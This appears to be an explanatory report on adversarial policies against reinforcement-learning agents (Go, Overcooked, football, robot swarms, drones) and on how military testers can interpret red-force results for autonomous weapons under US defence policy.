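An attacker can also be on the victims' own team. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) studies a group of agents that have learned to cooperate, one of which then follows an adversarial policy. In practice, somebody might hijack a robot or join a shared system under false pretences. The attacker cannot read the other agents' networks or alter what they observe. It has access to the full state of the simulation during training, but only to its own observations once deployed.

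The attacker tries to influence its teammates as much as possible. A common measure of influence is mutual information, which is high if one agent's action makes another's easier to predict:

I = H(a_ν) − H(a_ν | a_α)

Here a_α is the attacker's action, a_ν is a teammate's next action, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Both terms are also conditioned on the current state and the teammates' current actions. The attacker can raise I without influencing anyone by choosing actions that reflect what the teammate was going to do anyway, which makes the second term small. Li and colleagues therefore drop the second term. They also train another agent to choose a harmful target action for each teammate at every step, and the attacker learns to push its teammates towards those targets.

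The researchers report that the method caused severe failures of cooperation in StarCraft II and in simulated robots. Peng and colleagues object that the victims may have failed because they lost a useful teammate, rather than because the attacker misled them. In their experiments, making one team member act at random sharply increased failures. A traitor should do clearly more damage than a random or idle teammate before anyone concludes that it exploited the rest of the team.

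### Why an attacker has to be rational

A cooperative task makes this problem worse because the partners share a reward. An attacker can reduce the victim's reward by not doing its part or by standing in the way. Even a perfect victim fails against such an attacker, so the attack doesn't reveal the victim's weaknesses.

In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) use a small game like this one to explain the problem. Both players receive the number shown.

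| | Partner plays C | Partner plays D | Partner plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Victim plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Suppose the victim always plays A. An ordinary attacker will play E, which gives the victim −1 whatever it does, so the victim can learn nothing from it. No sensible partner would play E, because C or D always gives a higher score.

The team's solution is to require the attacker to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy that a partner could have. The attacker then solves

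minimise U_ν(π_ν, π_α), subject to π_α ∈ BR(π′) for some π′

where U_ν is the victim's expected reward and BR(π′) is the set of best responses to a partner with policy π′. This rules out E. It allows D, which is the best response to a partner that plays B. A victim that always plays A gets 0 against D, so it has a reason to play B some of the time. If it plays A and B equally often, it averages 0.5 against either rational choice. In a zero-sum game the requirement changes nothing, because harming the victim is already the best response to it.

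Checking the requirement directly would be difficult, so Rational Policy Gradient adds another agent called a manipulator. The attacker trains mostly with the manipulator and tries only to maximise its own reward. The manipulator adjusts its behaviour so that the attacker learns habits that hurt the victim. It calculates how a change in its behaviour would alter the attacker's next training step, and how that step would affect the victim's reward. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the attacker with the victim.

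In Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup, a victim trained through self-play scored 240 in a cramped kitchen when paired with a copy of itself, but 4.6 when paired with the rational attacker. The victim's policy relied on the cooks moving clockwise around each other, and the attacker had learned to go anticlockwise. The two met face to face, and each waited for the other to move.

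Going anticlockwise is a good way to cook when both partners do it, so this failure is much more informative than one caused by a partner that refuses to work. The victim had learned one convention and could not adapt to another. But the attacker did not adapt either, and a flexible partner would probably have stepped aside. The drop from 240 to 4.6 shows how badly two rigid agents can work together, and may exaggerate the trouble the victim would have with people.

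A simpler game gives some evidence about defences. Two agents who cannot see each other's positions collect red and green coins and earn a reward if they end up with the same colour. The team attacked each victim in three ways. A simple attacker minimised the victim's reward without having to be rational. A rational attacker did the same under the new constraint. A third, also rational, maximised regret, meaning it looked for behaviour with which another agent did well but the victim did badly. The table shows the victims' average rewards.

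| How the victim trained | Reward in training | Simple attacker | Rational attacker | Regret attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Against a rational attacker | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a rational regret attacker | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The simple attacker reduced every victim's reward to zero by collecting no coins. The second attacker found almost no weakness in the self-play victim, but the regret attacker cut that victim's reward to 0.16. A rational partner could therefore hurt the victim badly, and the second attacker had missed this even though it was searching for such weaknesses. Training against rational attackers helped a lot. The best defended victim's reward never fell below 0.84 against either rational attack, even though the attackers had trained specifically against it. However, the game is very simple, and Lauffer and colleagues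 have not proved that their method always produces a rational attacker.

### Searching for situations instead of opponents

Researchers can also use regret to find an agent's errors without training an opponent. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) introduced MADRID, which searches for situations in which an agent plays badly. They tested it on TiZero, which had trained for 45 days and was the best agent for 11-a-side games in Google Research Football. Casper and colleagues had tested their white-box attackers in the same simulator. The MADRID paper later became a chapter of Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*.

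A situation in MADRID is a list of starting positions for the ball and 20 players. The method needs no access to TiZero's network, but it does need control of the simulator, so that it can put everyone where it likes. For each situation θ, it estimates regret as

V_θ(π_R, π_T) − V_θ(π_T, π_T)

where π_T is TiZero and π_R is a reference policy. V is +1 if the first team named scores, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither scores within 128 steps. Suppose that the reference policy scores against TiZero, but TiZero does not score against its own copy from the same position. The regret is then 1, and TiZero has probably missed a chance. The 51 reference policies were 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the simulator. They were all weaker than TiZero in random situations.

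MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells and, for each reference policy, stores one situation per cell, assigned by the ball's position. It repeatedly picks a stored situation, moves the players and the ball slightly at random, and measures the regret again. The new situation replaces the one stored in its cell if it has higher regret. The grid forces the search to cover the whole pitch instead of returning many versions of one mistake.

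In about 90% of the situations MADRID ended up with, a weaker policy did better than TiZero. TiZero made some basic mistakes, such as often passing to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shooting at its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker could beat them by walking past with the ball.

The 90% figure probably includes some luck. Whether a shot goes in depends partly on chance, and MADRID averaged only four attempts per situation before keeping the situations that looked worst for TiZero. The search also does not show that an opponent could create these situations in a match that starts normally. The same doubt applied to Dennis's hand-built position for KataGo. An own goal is still a mistake, however the players are arranged.

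One clear advantage of MADRID over the attackers in Go is that it produces a varied collection of errors that developers could use for retraining. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest this but did not test it, so nobody knows whether TiZero would learn general lessons or only memorise those situations.

### Drones, aircraft and real robots

Published examples of an opponent trained against a drone swarm or an air-combat agent are hard to find, though military laboratories may have done such work without publishing it. Public research on drones mostly concerns other kinds of attack. In *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025), for example, the attacker distorts what a drone observes. To do this well, the attacker needs to know the drone's policy, but it can learn an imitation from the positions and speeds that aircraft broadcast without encryption. An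 opponent that attacks only through its own movements could train against the same imitation, so keeping a drone's network secret may offer limited protection.

*ASGARD* (2026) deals with attackers that alter a drone's own commands. It cites an earlier experiment in which retraining against a learned attacker reduced the attacker's success but did not eliminate it, much as in Go.

The closest evidence for air combat comes from testing an agent against unfamiliar opponents. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) trained an agent for simulated dogfights against one rule-based opponent, then tested it against eight variants from 400 random starting positions. The agent did well overall against all eight, but its performance "dramatically declined" in some cases. The opponent's rule for protecting its height mattered most, apparently because the agent had learned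 to exploit it. Nobody had trained the variants to beat the agent, so these tests probably understate what a determined opponent could do.

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) compared four standard tests of a simulated four-legged walking robot with an attacker that learned when and how to push it. The standard tests never made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, while the attacker made it fall every time. In a simpler experiment, the researchers retrained a robot to resist the attacker, then trained a new attacker that made it fall again. However, the new attacker could push in a direction that the first could not, so the retraining may have worked against the original pushes.

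At least one adversarial policy has worked on physical machines. Li and colleagues trained their traitor in simulation, froze it, and ran it on real robots, in what they describe as the first successful attack on a real-world robot swarm. The result shows that an attack trained in simulation can still work on hardware, where movements and sensors are less exact. The objection about lost teammates applies here too, because a swarm may do badly whenever one robot stops helping. Similar public results are hard to find for cars, military drones or combat aircraft, so the evidence for those systems still comes from simulation.

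## What a trained opponent can show about an autonomous system under test

Suppose a military test team trains a red force, the side that plays the enemy, against an autonomous weapon. If the red force wins, the team has to work out whether a real enemy could do the same, and if it loses, how much the result shows about the weapon. US policy already calls for weapons that work against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon's manual on operational testing of AI does not yet cover agents trained with reinforcement learning.

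### What US policy asks for

The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that these systems will function as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The 2012 version mentioned adaptive adversaries but not countermeasures, and it called for measures that would "ensure" this performance. Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, describes the new wording as a softer requirement.

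The softer wording is closer to what testing can deliver, since no test can ensure that a system will withstand every opponent. But the clause does not specify how much confidence is sufficient or which countermeasures are practicable, so it might not cover an exploit that takes a million practice games to find.

The directive's wording may also change. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that a June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had approved new targeting doctrine, which says that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official said that the Pentagon's AI does not currently select or strike targets autonomously.

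The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives detailed procedures for operational tests. Testers can use it to evaluate how an AI model performs in operationally relevant conditions, including under adversarial attack. However, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and explicitly excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature. It therefore doesn't cover agents trained like KataGo or OpenAI Five, although a weapon trained this way would still have to satisfy the directive.

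The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends adversarial testing and automated searches for unusual and borderline cases. It covers systems that use machine learning and those that follow complex rules. But its guidance is not binding, so a programme could follow the official rules without training an opponent.

Pressure to field some systems quickly makes it more important to record what a test covered. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for weapons that stop drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that approvers must reuse existing test results when commanders face the same threat, and must issue interim approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of the memo (Vincent,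 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Reusing results saves time, but an enemy that has learned a new tactic is no longer quite the same threat. A later approver can only judge whether the threat has changed if the test record describes the opponents the system faced.

### What a win and a defeat establish

A red force's win rate is only a lower bound on what the best possible attacker would achieve. If the red force wins, the system has a weakness under the test conditions, but the win doesn't reveal the cause or whether the weakness exists outside the simulator. A loss for the red force establishes even less, as KataGo's first defence against the cyclic attack illustrates.

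By May 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for five months. The original cyclic attacker played 50 games against the new network, which used 32 visits per move, and lost them all. To find the highest true win rate p that is compatible with this result, one can set the probability of 50 straight defeats to 2.5%, as in the two-sided 95% interval that Wang and colleagues use:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.025

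p = 1 − 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.071

The upper bound is about 7%, or 5.8% if the 95% bound is one-sided and uses 5% in place of 2.5%. Either figure would look reassuring in a test report.

Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of 400 games. The 95% interval is about 42% to 52%, far above the earlier bound. KataGo even had an advantage in the second test, because it used 4,096 visits instead of 32. With 100,000 visits, it still lost 7 of 40 games.

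The first calculation was correct, but it applied only to the original attacker playing that network at that setting. Even if that attacker had lost 5,000 games in a row, lowering the upper bound on its win rate to 0.07%, the retrained attacker would still have won nearly half of its games.

Testers can reduce this problem by training several attackers. If n separate training runs with the same method all fail, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the chance that another run would succeed is

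1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If several independent training runs all fail to produce an opponent that beats the system, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another run would succeed is 45% after five runs and 26% after ten. Getting the bound below 5% takes 59 failed runs. If each run used as much compute as the original cyclic attacker, 59 runs would take about 131,000 GPU-days, six times what it took to train the KataGo network that attacker beat. The bound would still apply only to the training method tested, and an enemy could use a different one.

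### The attacker's budget and access

The table shows how much training each opponent needed as a share of its victim's training. The Go figures use Tseng and colleagues' estimates of KataGo's training compute. The figure for the simulated runner compares time steps instead of compute.

| Victim | Opponent | Training as share of victim's | Victim's visits | Opponent won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Pass attacker | 0.1% | 1 | 99.9% |
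| Simulated runner | Attacker that lay down (best of five runs) | Under 3% | – | 86% |
| Go program defended over nine rounds | Bamboo-joint attacker | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attacker | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large-ring attacker | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original cyclic attacker | 10% | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
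| Go program defended over nine rounds | Ninth attacker | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Go program defended over nine rounds | KataGo, 2022, playing normally | 77% | 4,096 | 66% |
| Transformer Go program | Retrained cyclic attacker | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the attackers needed much less training than their victims. The ninth attacker, which could barely play Go, won 59% of games against the defended program after 26% as much training as that program had received. The 2022 version of KataGo, which beat the same program by being a stronger player, won 66% at the same number of visits after 77% as much training.

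The transformer is an exception only because it took little compute to train. Its attacker used 2,632 GPU-days, not much more than the original cyclic attacker. The attacker's compute as a percentage of the victim's helps to show whether the attacker exploited a fault or just trained more than its victim. Testers should also report the attacker's total compute, because the percentage doesn't show whether an enemy would have the resources for the attack.

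The original cyclic attacker shows how much a test result can depend on how long the attacker is trained. A team that stopped training it after about 164 GPU-days would have reported that search protected KataGo. After 1,206 GPU-days, the attacker won 94% of games against KataGo playing with 4,096 visits.

A single result at the end of training also doesn't show whether the attacker was still improving, so it is better to record the win rate throughout. This record can show that a defence is increasing the compute an attack needs. The retrained cyclic attacker reached a 47% win rate against the May 2023 network after 1,155 extra GPU-days, although it had already learned to capture rings. An attacker trained from scratch had reached 94% against the undefended network with about the same compute. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that much more defensive training of this type could eventually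 make KataGo impractical to exploit because of the compute required.

Whether a trained opponent can beat a system may depend on how the system is set up. Against the program defended over nine rounds, the bamboo-joint attacker won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days. At 4,096 visits, its win rate levelled off at 4%. Testers should therefore use the settings that operators will use, including any reduction in computing power needed to fit the network on a small drone.

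A tester's access to the system matters as much as its budget. In simulated football, the best attackers that could see inside their victims needed only a tenth of the training that black-box attackers did. A tester with limited money can therefore search more thoroughly by giving the red force access to the network. An independent team that cannot see inside the product will need a larger budget before its failure to find a weakness is equally convincing. In either case, the result means little unless the team reports what the red force could see, how long it trained, how many runs failed and whether it had practised against earlier versions of the system.

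### Judging a win in an invented drone test

The following example and all its figures are invented. A small interceptor drone guards a fuel depot by ramming incoming drones. A neural network controls the interceptor using estimates of the incoming drone's position, speed and tilt. Testers freeze the network and train a red (attacking) drone against it in a simulator.

The testers first watch the recordings. In some of its wins, the red drone hovered out of reach until the simulator's time limit, when the software counted the depot as lost. The testers correct this scoring error and train the red drone again. The retrained drone rocks from side to side as it approaches, and the interceptor swings wide and misses. The table gives the results after the correction.

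| Defender | Incoming drone | Drone reached the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor | Scripted | 8 of 100 |
| Interceptor | Trained red drone | 64 of 100 |
| Human pilots | Scripted | 20 of 100 |
| Human pilots | Trained red drone | 15 of 100 |
| Interceptor, tilt hidden | Scripted | 10 of 100 |
| Interceptor, tilt hidden | Trained red drone | 14 of 100 |
| Interceptor | Rocking at random | 11 of 100 |
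| Interceptor, second simulator | Trained red drone | 37 of 100 |
| Interceptor, outdoors | Scripted | 1 of 20 |
| Interceptor, outdoors | Trained red drone | 6 of 20 |
| Interceptor | Human pilot copying the red drone | 9 of 30 |
| Retrained interceptor | Same red drone | 2 of 100 |
| Retrained interceptor | Newly trained red drone | 41 of 100 |

Testing another competent defender can help show whether the problem lies in the network or the interceptor. The human pilots fly the same model of interceptor in the simulator. They do worse than the network against scripted drones but much better against the red drone, so the red drone must be exploiting a fault in the network. If it had beaten the pilots as often as it beats the network, the interceptor might be too slow, and retraining the network would probably not help. The red drone has to fly live against the pilots because a recording could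 not react to them.

**Testers can hide part of what the system sees.** Gleave and colleagues could hide the opponent from their simulated runner because it could still run without seeing it. An interceptor needs to see its target, so the testers hide only the target's tilt by always reporting level flight. This nearly removes the red drone's advantage and barely weakens the interceptor against scripted drones, so the network probably reacts too strongly to tilt. If hiding tilt had made no difference, the testers would have tried hiding speed next, or looked for a physical cause such as turbulence.

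A drone that rocks at random succeeds about as often as a scripted one, so rocking is not enough on its own, and the red drone must have learned when to do it. If random rocking had succeeded often, it would have pointed to a broader problem that an enemy could discover by accident.

In the second simulator, which models air resistance and sensor delay differently, the red drone still succeeds far more often than a scripted drone. Its advantage is smaller, though, so part of the original 64% depended on details of the first simulator. The red drone also does better in the outdoor flights, but if both types of drone were equally likely to get through, a difference at least as large as 6 against 1 would still occur about 9% of the time. The testers need more flights before they can claim that the exploit works on real drones.

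Testers can ask a person to reproduce the exploit. A pilot studies the recordings, then flies the incoming drone in the simulator and reaches the depot in 9 of 30 attempts. An enemy could therefore use the exploit without a trained network on its drones. If the pilot had failed, the reason might have been that the exploit needs timing only a computer can manage, but an enemy could still have used it by installing the trained network.

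**Testers should retrain the red force after every fix.** Once the developers have trained the interceptor against the red drone, that drone almost never gets through. But a newly trained red drone succeeds in 41 of 100 flights by rocking more slowly, so the fix stopped the first attack without removing the underlying weakness. The developers should then fix the interceptor again, and the testers should train another red drone against it. The testers should also repeat the scripted flights after each fix, because the runner that trained only against its attacker lost much of its skill against a normal opponent.

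The invented team can report that the network has a fault in how it responds to tilt, that a person can exploit this fault in simulation, and that one round of retraining did not remove it. The team should not tell commanders to expect 64% of enemy drones to get through, because that figure comes from an opponent with unlimited practice against a frozen target in one simulator.

### Would a real enemy find the exploit?

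Critics can argue that a real enemy would not have the advantages of an opponent trained in a simulator. The Go attackers queried KataGo's network freely, and the original cyclic attacker played about a million games. An enemy would not normally have a copy of a secret weapon's network. It would lose a drone or reveal its methods in many of its attempts, and the developers might update the system before the enemy had learned much. A trick found in training might also rely on something that exists only in the simulator.

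The Go results give this argument some support. The cyclic attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, neither of which it had trained against. Most of the attackers that beat defended programs also needed new training against those programs. An enemy without access to the current system might have an attack that worked on last year's version but no longer works.

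Supporters can reply that using an exploit does not require repeating the work of finding it. The attacker needed a million games to discover the cyclic attack, but Pelrine learned it from game records and used it against several programs without querying their networks. An enemy could likewise do the extensive training against a substitute system, then teach its pilots the exploit.

An enemy that recovered a working drone might also be able to feed its network artificial sensor data and record the responses, which would amount to gray-box access. Encryption or a self-destruct mechanism could prevent this, but the enemy might need only one intact drone. Even without one, an enemy that meets the same system every week can collect recordings and train an imitation of it. The enemy's pilots can also share what works, as players did during OpenAI's Arena.

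Low success rates may matter too if attempts are cheap. If each drone has an independent 3.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.035)²⁰ ≈ 51%

This would be worrying only if the exploit succeeded more often than an ordinary attack, which might already get through more than 3.5% of the time. The drones' chances of getting through would probably not be independent, since they would all face the same network.

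Go results alone can't settle the dispute. The Go programs had much in common, including their training method and the rules of the game, so attacks may transfer between them more easily than between weapons from different manufacturers. But the attacker's low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo may understate the risk, because a human enemy could adapt to a new opponent, as Pelrine did.

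A more direct test would train a red force against a substitute and then use it against the real system without further training. The substitute could be another manufacturer's interceptor or an imitation built from recorded flights. If the red force did no better than ordinary attackers, the critics would have a strong case for that system. If it did much better, keeping the network secret would offer little protection. Testers could vary the number of recorded flights used to build the imitation to estimate how many encounters an enemy would need.

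Outdoor trials could settle whether the behaviour exists only in simulation. They should include ordinary drones as well as trained ones, because both may perform differently outside. A separate group of pilots, who had seen no recordings from the trained red force, could get a fixed number of flights to find a weakness. Their results would be the best evidence of what an enemy could learn from repeated encounters alone. Engineers could also try to extract the network from a damaged drone, to check how much access an enemy would gain by capturing one.

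Until somebody runs such tests on a particular weapon, it seems sensible to treat an exploit found in simulation as a real fault of unknown military importance. The critics are right that its success rate is a poor forecast of losses in war. That is a reason to find out how much access and practice the exploit requires, which would also help decide whether it counts as a "practicable" countermeasure under the directive.

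### When the red force has faults of its own

A trained red force is also a neural network agent, so it can have the same kinds of weaknesses as the system it tests, and that system may win by exploiting them. For example, the agent in the simulated dogfights from 2024 seems to have learned to exploit its training opponent's rule for protecting its altitude.

This risk is greatest when developers use the same red force for training and for the final test. Training then rewards the system for learning the red force's habits, and a perfect score may show little more than that it has learned them. For supervised learning, the Department of Defense manual requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the training data and that developers never see. A red force trained by a separate team and kept away from the developers would serve the same purpose.

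Testers can also freeze the red force and train an opponent against it. If a weak player quickly learns to beat it, the tested system's victories over it deserve little weight. A simpler check is to look at how the tested system won. In four of the ten KataGo victories that Pelrine studied, the attacker missed a chance to capture the ring, so a more careful attacker might have won.

Testing against an attacker that plays badly also does not show how the system would fare against a skilled enemy. The bamboo-joint attacker won only 4% of games against the defended Go program at 4,096 visits, but the 2022 version of KataGo beat the same program in 66% of games at that setting, just by playing well. A weapon could likewise withstand every strange manoeuvre and still lose to a faster drone or a good pilot.

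A test programme therefore needs competent conventional opponents to measure how the system usually performs, attackers trained to find its faults, and people who combine conventional skill with the attackers' methods. Pelrine was more dangerous than the program he learned from in one respect, because he could play well while he set up the ring and adjust when his opponent did something unexpected. Expert pilots who have studied a trained red force's flights could do the same in a drone test, and their methods would be closer than the red force's to those of an enemy who had discovered the weakness.
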